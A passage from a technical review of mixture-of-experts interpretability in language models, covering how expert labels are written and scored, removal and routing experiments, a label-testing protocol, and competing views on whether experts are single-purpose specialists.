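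The descriptions can be long. The one for expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers injuries ("bruised", "blister"), technical and legal notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only about 0.03 to its score.

To test a description, Lasy and colleagues used 15 passages containing tokens routed to the expert and 85 containing none. They marked the expert's tokens in the first group and random tokens in the second. GPT-5.6 Luna rated from 0 to 4 how well the marked tokens matched the description, and they counted a rating of 2 or more as a prediction that the expert was active.

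The negative passages may be easier to classify than ordinary text. If an expert received a random eighth of all tokens, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would contain no tokens routed to it. Such passages are therefore likely to be unusual, and a vague label might be enough to rule them out.

Lasy and colleagues also had people judge 150 of the examples. Two people agreed with each other on 81% of them, and people agreed with the scorer on 86%. This is good evidence that the scorer applies the descriptions much as a person would, although it doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

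### The scores

These are the mean F1 scores from the test by Lasy and colleagues. The predictions in the second row come from the Unigram Lookup baseline.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of top 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, a list of top tokens does little better than always answering "active". Asking a language model to summarise the list in words raised the score from 0.30 to 0.35. When the list paired each token with the previous one, a summary raised the score from 0.31 to 0.42, the same as for descriptions written from whole passages without sparse autoencoder features. Summarising token pairs is therefore a simple way to get a better label from a routing log alone.

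The summary itself may not account for the whole gain. A program applied the raw lists mechanically, while the scorer applied the summaries and could read the surrounding text. A summary can also cover tokens that aren't on the list. For example, "days of the week" covers "Sunday" even if the list contains only "Monday" and "Thursday".

### Why the two sets of scores aren't comparable

Herbst and colleagues report F1 above 0.8 for most experts, but their method scores only 0.31 to 0.38 in the other test. Part of the difference comes from the proportion of positive examples. Always answering "active" finds every positive, so recall is 1 and precision equals the fraction of examples that are positive:

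- with 10 positives and 10 negatives, F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67
- with 15 positives and 85 negatives, F1 = 2 × 0.15 × 1 / (0.15 + 1) = 0.26

The test design also changes the F1 of a useful label. Suppose the scorer, using such a label, accepts 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. In the first design, it accepts 8 positives and 2 negatives, for an F1 of 0.80. In the second, it accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives, and F1 falls to 0.55, although the label is equally accurate in both.

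The remaining difference probably comes from the test examples and the scorer's instructions. Herbst and colleagues tested labels on the same kind of extreme excerpts that the explainer had read, while Lasy and colleagues used passages containing any token routed to the expert. Lasy and colleagues also gave their scorer stricter instructions, which warned against false positives and required more than a shared word or topic for a match.

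RouterInterp's lead over the other method on the same test is more meaningful, but the test measures routing prediction, which favours RouterInterp because the other method selects passages by the size of the expert's output.

Another weakness of both tests is that the scorer sees marked tokens and doesn't have to work out which ones the expert would process. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an example from a sparse autoencoder, where a feature's label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 when the scorer judged marked tokens but only 0.19 when it had to predict the feature's activity token by token. The second score was lower because the label didn't indicate which parts of an address activate the feature.

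The score for a single expert can also change with the sample. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly labelled and scored features in two dense models, using different random examples each time. When the scorer judged whole passages, differences between features that persisted across samples accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores in one model and 7% in the other. The average score over all features barely changed. If expert labels behave similarly, a layer's mean F1 is fairly trustworthy, but a ranking of its experts by F1 is not.

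### Narrow labels and broad labels

A label that is too narrow has low recall because the scorer rejects valid examples. Herbst and colleagues describe several such failures:

| Expert | Label, shortened | Precision | Recall | F1 | What the label missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 11, expert 5 | Second half of common abbreviations | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.46 | Word beginnings, file paths, web addresses |
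| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 10 | Verbs of achievement and overcoming | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | Ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call" |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 54 | Explanations after "this" or "that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | Explanations with other subjects |

The scorer accepted only one to three of the ten positives and no negatives. F1 is low because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, in this case recall.

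In two of the three cases, the explainer generalised from a pattern that happened to be common in its sample. The abbreviation "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 excerpts for the first expert, and 12 of the 20 for the ERNIE expert had "this" or "that" as the subject. For the OLMoE verb expert, the explainer seems to have relied too heavily on a few striking words such as "defeat" and "prevail". A person who reads a top-token profile and remembers the three most vivid entries can make the same mistake.

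A broad label matches too many tokens. If an expert works mainly on code, "technical text" would match most of its tokens, but also most code tokens that go to other experts. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions written from whole passages had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.81. Summaries of token pairs had 0.39 and 0.59, and RouterInterp's descriptions had 0.47 and 0.64. Even with RouterInterp, the scorer accepted slightly more wrong passages than right ones.

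Publishing precision and recall along with F1 helps because low recall suggests adding the missing cases to the label, while low precision suggests looking for the context that the label leaves out.

### Does the expert do what the label says?

Predicting when an expert is active doesn't show what it contributes. Herbst and colleagues tested the contributions of 30 OLMoE experts, ten each from layers 4, 9 and 14, with a trigger-and-target test. For each expert, Gemini used only the label to write 20 short texts, each with a trigger word that should go to the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. The researchers checked the texts by hand.

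In the example "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. For an expert with a label about role-playing games, one text ends with "add your Strength", and the target is "modifier".

They then ran the texts through OLMoE and ranked the layer's 64 experts by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each expert's output adds to the target's logit:

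contribution ≈ (routing weight × expert's output, after normalisation) · target's output vector

The target's output vector is its row in the table used to score next tokens. Suppose a closing bracket has the vector (1, 0.5) in the toy model, and that there is no normalisation. Expert 2 adds 0.73 × (1, −1) to the hidden state, which raises the bracket's logit by 0.37. Expert 1 adds 0.27 × (2, 3), which raises it by 0.95. Expert 1 therefore raises the logit more, even though its routing weight is much lower.

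In most of the matched texts, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On control texts written for other experts in the layer, the router didn't choose the labelled expert 80% of the time, and it contributed almost nothing to the target.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any chosen expert that raises the target's logit at all is in the top eight. An expert chosen at the average rate would be absent for 87.5% of random tokens, so the 80% for the controls is no better than chance. The better evidence is the contrast between the two kinds of text, and the cases where the expert ranked first.

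Direct logit attribution also measures only an expert's direct effect on the output. It leaves out how an expert in layer 4 can change what the next 11 layers do. Herbst and colleagues consider vocabulary projections noisy in early layers. A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, since the expert may raise the logits of competing words even more. The method also doesn't change anything in the model, so it can't establish what would have happened without the expert. Herbst and colleagues call the results causal attribution, but they also recommend checking labels by removing experts.

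### Removing the expert

A removal test runs the model twice on the same text, with and without the expert's output. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, define the expert's importance for a token as

change in loss = loss without the expert − loss with the expert

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Unlike direct logit attribution, this includes everything that later layers do with the expert's output.

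There are two ways to remove an expert. Setting its output to zero measures what the expert contributed. In the toy layer, doing this to expert 1 changes the layer's output from (1.27, 0.08) to (0.73, −0.73). Preventing the router from choosing the expert measures how well the layer works with a substitute. When expert 1 is blocked this way, the router chooses expert 4 instead, with a routing weight of 0.12, and expert 2's weight rises to 0.88.

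Removing an expert may have little effect even if its label is correct. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of each token's eight experts in OLMoE, and in the layers they tested from 0 to 9, the average loss rose by less than 0.083, which raises perplexity by at most 9%. In layer 15, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155. A removal test in the early or middle layers may therefore show almost no effect, whether or not the label is correct.

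In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) removed one expert that Qwen3-30B-A3B had chosen in texts about religion, and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert. Removing the chosen expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more, but the 95% interval for this difference ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less, so the result is inconclusive.

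Adding experts had a clearer effect. Athmaram and colleagues forced the router to include experts associated with religion in 16 middle layers, at about the weight a top-ranked expert normally gets. Religious words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, while adding random experts at the same weight didn't make them more likely. On a second list of religious words, however, the increase was too uncertain to rule out no effect. These results suggest that experts associated with a subject can push the model towards it even when the model doesn't depend on any one of them.

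Removal works better in models with many tiny experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models with 1,024 experts per layer, each of which can write in only one direction, and labelled each expert by the words its direction promotes. Blocking random experts changed nothing, but blocking an expert with a label about time lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking one with a geographic label lowered the probability of place names by 23.2%.

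But that control is weak because each layer uses only about a dozen of its experts for a token and would almost never have chosen a random one. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, which Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute to the router rarely choosing them for the test texts. A removal test should therefore use only positions where the router chose the expert, and compare the effect with that of removing another expert chosen at the same position.

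### Was the chosen expert the useful one?

A label based on routing describes the tokens that the router sends to an expert, which may not be the tokens that the expert processes best. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* tests this by trying other experts on the same token. The researchers took correct solutions that the model had written to hard mathematics problems. For each token in one layer, they drew 32 alternative sets of experts, each the same size as the original set, from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. They ran the rest of the model with each set and recorded the probability of the token that actually came next.

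They grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets. Tokens above 90% were confident, those between 50% and 90% ambiguous, and the rest fragile. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Group | Fraction of tokens | Router's set was the best of the 33 | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
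| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly matters for confident tokens. For fragile tokens, the best set raised the probability of the right token by 20.4 percentage points, and the router's own set was the best less often than the 3% expected from picking one of the 33 sets at random. The gap for fragile tokens was 11.8 points in gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 in OLMoE and 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

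According to the paper, this happens because training never compares different sets of experts on the same token. The loss depends only on the experts that ran, so the router gets no signal that another set would have done better. Load balancing doesn't provide one either, because it depends only on how many tokens each expert gets.

The 20-point gap overstates how badly the router chooses. The researchers found the best set by looking at the correct next token, which the router can't do, and the best of 33 attempts will nearly always beat any particular one. The alternatives were also random variations on the router's own ranking, so its set may tend to rank near the middle. The router's set was among the top ten for 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance.

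Some of the gap seems avoidable. The researchers retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the better sets. This slightly improved results on competition mathematics in both models they tried, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b.

A label should distinguish the tokens an expert receives from the tokens it handles well. An expert may receive the closing steps of algebra problems even when another expert would handle them better, especially on the difficult tokens where the choice of expert matters most.

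### A protocol for testing a label

The following procedure combines the stronger parts of these studies. The running example is an expert with the label "closes LaTeX brackets".

1. **Split the label into claims and fix the wording.** The routing claim might be "receives tokens inside LaTeX formatting commands", and the effect claim "makes a closing bracket more likely as the next token". Neither should change once testing starts.

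2. **Set aside whole documents.** Splitting by passage could put two parts of one paper on both sides, and the label might then succeed because of that paper's notation. A second collection of text guards against labels that hold only for one source. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, a group of experts for Spanish appeared selective on one collection, but on another, removing it also did considerable harm to Arabic.

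3. **Sample individual token positions at random.** This keeps the proportion of positives close to the expert's real traffic and includes ordinary cases as well as extreme ones. If the scorer finds 8 of 10 positives, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 49% to 94%. With 160 of 200, it narrows to between 74% and 85%.

4. **Add difficult negatives and score them separately.** These should be tokens with the same IDs, from the same kind of document, that the router sent elsewhere. For the LaTeX expert, they would include letters and braces in formulas. A label that fails here may still be right about the subject but miss the context that determines the routing.

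5. **Have the scorer judge each position without knowing the answer.** Mark one token in every example, whether or not it went to the expert. Have a person judge a sample too, and repeat the test with new random positions to see how much the score varies.

6. **Compare the label with simpler predictions.** Report precision, recall and F1 beside the scores for always answering "active", for a token list, and for labels of other experts in the layer. It is also worth testing a shorter version of the label. If "LaTeX formulas" predicts routing as well as "LaTeX formatting commands", the evidence doesn't support the extra detail.

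7. **Remove the expert where the router chose it.** At each position, measure the change in the log probability of the target, here a closing bracket. Then restore the expert and remove another chosen expert with a similar routing weight times output norm. The label's effect is the difference:

   effect = (fall in log probability without the labelled expert) − (fall without the control expert)

A label is easier to test at positions where the target is likely but not certain. Athmaram and colleagues couldn't have detected much of a fall for clock times, because the model already gave the right tokens a probability of 99.98%.

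8. **Check that the effect is specific.** Repeat the removal at positions that don't fit the label but where the router also chose the expert. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* has a useful rule for groups of experts, which its researchers fixed in advance: the largest effect elsewhere must be at most a third of the effect on the intended target. For a single expert, the same threshold is a reasonable starting point.

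If the label passes the routing tests but removing the expert has no specific effect, the label should describe only what the expert receives. The expert may still contribute something that other experts can replace, and removing several experts with similar labels at once would test that. If removing the expert has the predicted effect but the label predicts routing badly, the expert probably does other things as well, and the label should be presented as a description of one of its functions.

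## Whether experts are single-purpose specialists

Giving an expert a one-line label assumes it has one function, and researchers disagree about whether experts work that way. Some believe experts specialise in subjects, such as code or medicine. Others believe each expert does one narrow task, while others believe an expert can have several unrelated functions. Some also see specialisation as a by-product of how the model arranges its hidden states, in ways that people may be unable to describe.

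The views rest on different measurements, so some of them can be true together:

| View of experts | Main evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specialists | Some experts get more tokens from certain subjects and hold more neurons for them | Routing and neurons |
| Narrow task specialists | Single neurons identify concepts, and short labels fit each expert's strongest passages | Neurons and outputs |
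| Several unrelated roles | The features that predict an expert's selection cover many subjects | Routing |
| By-product of geometry | Similar hidden states lead to similar experts | Routing |

### Experts as domain specialists

OLMoE's domain charts are the usual evidence for this view, but vocabulary could explain much of what they show. Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence by looking at neurons, the intermediate numbers that an expert computes between its input and its output. They score each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output on text from one domain:

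importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × length of the neuron's output vector

They did this in six models, using text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% for random sets. The gap largely remained for tokens that occur in every domain, so vocabulary can't explain all of it.

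Neurons that were important for only one domain were spread unevenly over many experts. In an average layer, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of a domain's neurons. As a group, these experts also received a larger share of that domain's routing than of other domains' routing, by 26.0 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 13.5 in OLMoE and 3.7 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

Some of this agreement comes from how the score is calculated. The score sums contributions over all the tokens an expert receives, so an expert that receives more mathematics tends to have neurons that look important for mathematics. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens, the median correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing preferences fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, though it stayed positive in every model.

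The format of the text also mattered. Multiple-choice and free-form text in the same category shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. Some apparent subject preferences may therefore be format preferences. Zhou and colleagues conclude that each expert serves several domains but receives more text from those whose neurons it holds.

### Experts as narrow task specialists

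Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform specific operations, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX. Their case starts with neurons. To find out whether a single neuron can identify a concept, they trained probes that could read only k neurons:

1. They collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half of them examples of it.
2. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router sent there.
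3. They selected the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples.
4. They trained a classifier on three quarters of the remaining tokens and tested it on the rest.

They tested 12 models on 58 concepts covering parts of speech, LaTeX, code and natural-language text, and varied k from 1 to 64. For each concept, they reported the score of each model's best layer. In mixture-of-experts models, a layer's score was that of its best expert.

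Mixture-of-experts models often came close to their best scores with a single neuron, while dense models usually needed more. OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token.

Models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which uses 25% of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) had already linked sparser routing to more monosemantic experts in toy networks. In those networks, experts that represented more features cleanly were generally less active on arbitrary inputs but much more active when their own features were present.

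### Does picking the best expert favour these models?

OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while a dense model with 32 layers has 32 feed-forward networks. The best of 1,024 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of 32, even if all the components are equally good.

Testing only the tokens that reach an expert adds more noise. An average OLMoE expert would receive 625 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving about 156 for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every probe had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best dense layer would score about 82% and the best expert about 90%.

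This filtering can also upset the balance between examples and non-examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token an example gets an F1 of 0.95. Unless the researchers rebalanced the two groups, the router could account for some of the score.

The link with sparser routing has a similar problem. Mixtral has 256 experts in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, so the sparser model also has many more chances to produce a high score.

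*Output Dilution* (2026) trained probes to detect moral content in each of OLMoE's experts. At an early checkpoint, 1,006 of the 1,024 probes were more than 75% accurate, and the ranking of experts across checkpoints was mostly noise. Someone who looked only at the top-scoring expert could have mistaken it for a moral specialist, when nearly every expert carried the information.

Herbst and colleagues deliberately chose the best component, to compare the most interpretable parts of each architecture. This is a reasonable way to test whether a clean neuron exists somewhere in the model, but it doesn't show that a typical neuron is clean. The advantage they found for mixture-of-experts models holds for nearly all the concepts, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it. A fairer comparison would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. It could also divide each dense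 layer into 64 random groups of neurons, so that both kinds of model have a similar number of candidates.

### Four kinds of role

Herbst and colleagues sorted their expert labels into four kinds of role:

| Role | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Responds to "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes other word fragments |
| Syntactic | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Responds to "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like" and "alike" |
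| Semantic | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Responds to legal and patent documents and promotes "patents" and "inventor" |
| Operational | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Responds inside LaTeX formatting and promotes closing brackets |

Some experts appear to be even narrower. One in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Another in layer 14 of OLMoE expands abbreviations from role-playing games, such as "DR" for "Damage Reduction".

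In these examples, early experts tend to join word fragments and middle ones to handle syntax. Deeper experts add subject knowledge, and the last ones keep formatting valid. Herbst and colleagues call this only a loose hierarchy, and the examples don't show how common each role is. The semantic role also overlaps with the domain view, since an expert for legal and patent documents is a fairly narrow domain specialist.

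The labels come from 20 of each expert's strongest excerpts, so the roles may not describe what the expert does on other text. Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE and tested the labels on ordinary routed passages. For 19% of the experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

### Why finer clusters give higher scores

Herbst and colleagues' divergence scores compare an expert's mix of token clusters with its layer's average, without depending on labels. The routing score covers the tokens the expert receives, and the output score covers the tokens it promotes.

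In OLMoE, the routing scores rose in the early layers and again, more strongly, in the middle ones. The output scores rose sharply in the last layers, where they were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that late experts perform precise tasks instead of covering broad subjects.

Scores computed with different numbers of clusters aren't directly comparable. If the small clusters fit inside the large ones, dividing the vocabulary more finely can raise the divergence but can't lower it. Subtracting the score of a random expert corrects for small samples but doesn't remove this effect.

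The table shows three hypothetical experts in a layer with ten broad clusters. Each broad cluster contains 500 narrow ones, and all the clusters are equally common in the layer.

| What the expert promotes | Score with 10 clusters | Score with 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one broad cluster | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Five narrow clusters from the same broad cluster | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 500 narrow clusters, 50 from each broad cluster | 0 | 0.76 |

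The increase is largest for the third expert, whose outputs come from every part of the vocabulary. A score that rises with the number of clusters therefore fits an expert with unrelated roles at least as well as one with a single narrow task. Researchers could distinguish the two by counting how many broad clusters an expert's top narrow clusters come from.

### Experts with several unrelated roles

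Lasy and colleagues propose the superposed specialisation hypothesis, under which each expert handles a collection of fine-grained patterns with little in common. The name comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

Their starting point is the pigeonhole principle. Text contains far more narrow subjects and constructions, or micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so some experts must handle several. This doesn't establish that the micro-domains are unrelated, since an expert could handle anatomy, diseases and surgery. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect a more varied mix:

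- **Interference.** Features that share neurons disturb each other mainly when they are active together. Anatomy and surgery often are, but spices and C code almost never are, so an expert can handle spices and code with little interference.
- **Load balancing.** Balancing over small batches spreads each subject over all the experts, so every expert receives pieces of many subjects.

Related subjects may need similar processing, so grouping them could have an advantage that is missing from the interference argument. The load-balancing argument explains why an expert receives text from many subjects, but that text could still have something in common. For example, an expert that received opening brackets from code, recipes and legal documents would have a single task.

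The direct evidence comes from descriptions that a language model wrote for individual experts. It described one expert as active for both spices and C preprocessor directives such as "#include", and another as active for both medical conditions and electronic components. It's hard to see what task the two topics in either pair would share.

### Counting the subjects

Lasy and colleagues measured how varied each expert's features are. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted its selection. They used a language model to describe each feature and a text-embedding model to convert the descriptions into vectors. They then grouped the vectors into 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

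The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. If an expert covered one domain, the count should be 1. If its features were a random selection and the clusters were equally large, the expected count would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6

The results are about two thirds of that, so an expert's features are more alike than random ones but still cover many subjects.

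These numbers depend considerably on the choice of 50 clusters. With 10 clusters, random features would give a count of 8.8, and no expert could score above 10. With 500, random features would give 19.6, and even a purely medical expert might score highly because anatomy, diseases and medicines would fall into different clusters. Lasy and colleagues chose 50 because it gave well-separated clusters, but such clusters aren't necessarily as broad as domains. A count of 11 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an expert covers more than one domain.

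The random figure also depends on cluster sizes. If five clusters each contained 10% of the features and the other 45 shared the rest equally, random features would give a count of 13.4. The experts would then be closer to random than in the published comparison, which would strengthen the case for unrelated roles.

Another complication is that Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, although several experts process each token. Suppose that 15 of an expert's 20 strongest features are about medicine, but 12 of those are slightly stronger in another expert. The rule replaces those 12 with weaker features that could be about anything, which would probably raise the count. But it can also remove general features that are strong in many experts, so its overall effect is unclear. Repeating the count without the rule, and comparing it with a count for features shuffled between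 experts, would settle this.

The clusters also group descriptions by meaning rather than by what the expert does. For example, features for closing a LaTeX formula, an HTML tag and a quotation could fall into three clusters, even if an expert handles all three in the same way.

### How a top-ten list hides a role

A top-token profile can make an expert with several roles look like a specialist in one. Suppose a hypothetical expert receives 10,000 tokens:

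| Token | Occurrences in the sample | Sent to the expert | Share | Part of the expert's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten spice names | 210 each | 200 each | 95% | 20% |
| "define" | 2,500 | 1,000 | 40% | 10% |
| "#" | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 30% |
| "include" | 8,000 | 2,000 | 25% | 20% |
| Many other tokens | Varies | 2,000 in total | Below 10% | 20% |

The ten spice names have the highest shares, so they fill the top-ten list. Using the Wilson lower bound doesn't remove them, because it is 0.91 for each spice. A reader of the list would call this a spice expert, although spices make up only a fifth of its traffic and the three tokens from preprocessor directives make up 60%.

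Ranking by raw count would put those three tokens first, but a reader might miss the spices. A better check is to draw 100 of the expert's tokens at random, with the text around them, and sort them by role. About 20 would be spices and 60 would be parts of directives.

### Specialisation as a by-product of geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick accept that routers often send text from different domains to different experts. They argue that this comes from the hidden states, because the router is only a linear map from those states to scores, and that there is little reason to expect the states to follow human categories.

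Their best evidence is that routing is often counterintuitive. For example, two models' solutions to the same mathematics problem share no more experts than one model's solutions to different problems. The researchers also repeated unrelated texts up to 12 times. With more repetitions, the texts' expert use became more alike, until it approached the similarity normally found within one domain. Repetition strengthens a direction that the tokens' hidden states share, without adding subject matter.

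This account explains where specialisation comes from, so it doesn't rule out the other views. If a model represents spices in a distinctive way and its router sends them to one expert, that expert still handles spices. The experiments also mostly compare patterns across many experts, so they provide little evidence about whether a person could describe an individual expert.

Understanding expert specialisation seems easier than understanding hidden states, although Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that it is at least as hard. Most directions in a hidden state don't affect OLMoE's router, so explaining its routing doesn't require explaining all of them. Descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features also predict routing better than token lists do, but these descriptions are far from complete.

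### Changes during training

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which measures specialisation using sparse autoencoder features. The index doesn't move steadily in one direction during training, and it doesn't keep rising as models get better. The paper suggests that there is an optimal amount of specialisation, so a model with sharper profiles isn't necessarily better.

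An expert can also change internally while its routing stays much the same. Zhou and colleagues found many transitions between OLMoE checkpoints in which at most 5% of the routing moved between experts, but the ranking of neurons by importance changed noticeably. Between the first and last pretraining checkpoints, the correlation between neuron rankings was only 0.34. Two checkpoints with nearly identical profiles may therefore process the same tokens differently.

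### Is the top expert enough?

Interpreting experts one at a time would be easier to justify if a single expert contributed most of the output for each token. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *MoE Lens*, argue that this is true of DeepSeekMoE, which runs six of its 64 routed experts for each token, plus two shared experts. Only a few of the routed experts received a much larger share of any domain's tokens than an even split would give them.

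They then compared the hidden state after adding only the top-weighted expert's output with the hidden state after adding all six. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, reached 0.95 in some layers. Using only the top expert raised perplexity by about 5%.

The cosine similarity is weak evidence because both hidden states include the same vector from before the experts ran. Suppose this vector is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1), and all six experts together add (0, −1). The results are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98 even though the experts' contributions point in opposite directions. The small rise in perplexity is better evidence, but it could also mean that the rest of the model makes up for the missing experts.

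In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found that lower-ranked experts often improve next-token prediction. With the router's choices held fixed in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, adding these experts helped in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In a separate experiment, models trained with two active experts did better than models trained with one in all three runs.

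Tian and colleagues also found that the experts chosen for a token tend to cover overlapping directions in its hidden state. Two experts can process similar information differently, so this overlap doesn't make them redundant. A profile of only the top expert would miss what the others add.

### Reading groups and paths of experts

A single expert has to handle many kinds of token, but a combination of experts can be much more specific. The combination can be the group that the router selects in one layer, or the path a token takes through the experts of successive layers.

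Wang, Xu and colleagues identified groups of experts they call "standing committees", but the members of these groups depend on how many experts the model uses. OLMoE normally has eight active experts. When the researchers repeated their analysis with six, only 39% of the original committee members remained on average, and with four, only 17% did.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, make the case for paths. They split each hidden state into two parts:

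hidden state = part the router can read + part the router can't read

The router reads only part of each token's representation, while the chosen experts receive all of it. In six models, information about the language, the token ID and its position was mostly in the part the router doesn't read, especially in the middle layers. The directions that the router reads also change from layer to layer. Ye and colleagues therefore argue that each routing decision sorts tokens coarsely, and that several decisions together sort them finely.

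Five hundred colons traced through Qwen3-30B-A3B took visibly different paths depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. A profile of token IDs would combine all three uses.

Ye and colleagues also ran about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens whose top experts matched in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

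To check which part of the hidden state was responsible, they clustered each part separately and counted the different token IDs among ten examples from each cluster. Clusters based on the part the router can read averaged 4.3 token IDs, compared with 1.1 for the other part. This suggests routing groups tokens by function more than by their exact form.

Paths are more uniform than experts partly because there are so many of them. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that take exactly the same one are likely to be very similar. Grouping tokens by path also doesn't measure how much of a concept each path covers. If "cholesterol" takes hundreds of paths in different sentences, each path could be easy to label even though the concept is spread across all of them. Measuring recall as well as coherence would show whether paths are a practical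 alternative to experts.

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether paths affect what the model does. In layers 8 to 39 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they forced colons from Python type annotations onto the path for clock times. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters the model wrote, compared with 2% for a random path.

Paths for subjects had a weaker effect. The researchers built a path for religion from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. It made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was only 0.8%, and the generated text changed little. Of the nine subjects, only religion and money had a strong effect, and six, including medicine, food and travel, had no reliable effect.

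These experiments gave the forced experts about 96% of the routing weight, whereas a top-ranked expert normally gets about 42%, so the measured effects are larger than the paths would have in ordinary use. The results still support looking beyond a single layer, because forcing the path through all the middle layers raised the probability of a subject's words 17 to 28 times, while forcing only the few experts that its Chinese and English words had in common raised it 2 to 4 times.

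### Where the views conflict

An expert can have unrelated roles even if each of its neurons has only one. For example, half of an expert's neurons could respond to spices and the other half to preprocessor directives. Herbst and colleagues' probes would find neurons with a single role, and Lasy and colleagues would still find that the router uses the expert for two unrelated purposes. Both results can therefore be right.

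Little evidence suggests that experts are devoted to one broad domain. Zhou and colleagues found experts with clear domain preferences, but those experts also process text from other domains. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about experts that seem to specialise in a language. An expert may often be active on Spanish text, but Spanish may be a small part of the text it processes.

The real disagreement is whether a short label can describe a whole expert. Herbst and colleagues say it usually can, while Lasy and colleagues need long descriptions that list several patterns. Lasy and colleagues have the better evidence on routing because they tested descriptions on ordinary tokens as well as on the strongest examples. It's less clear who is right about what experts do with the tokens they receive. Lasy and colleagues themselves suggest that a router might group unrelated tokens because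 they need similar processing, but they haven't tested this.

Whether an expert with two apparently unrelated roles is a single-purpose specialist can be tested by removing its output separately at tokens from each role. If removing the expert makes a closing bracket less likely in both cases, the two roles are probably one task. If it makes file names less likely after "#include" and cooking words less likely after "cumin", the expert has two tasks.
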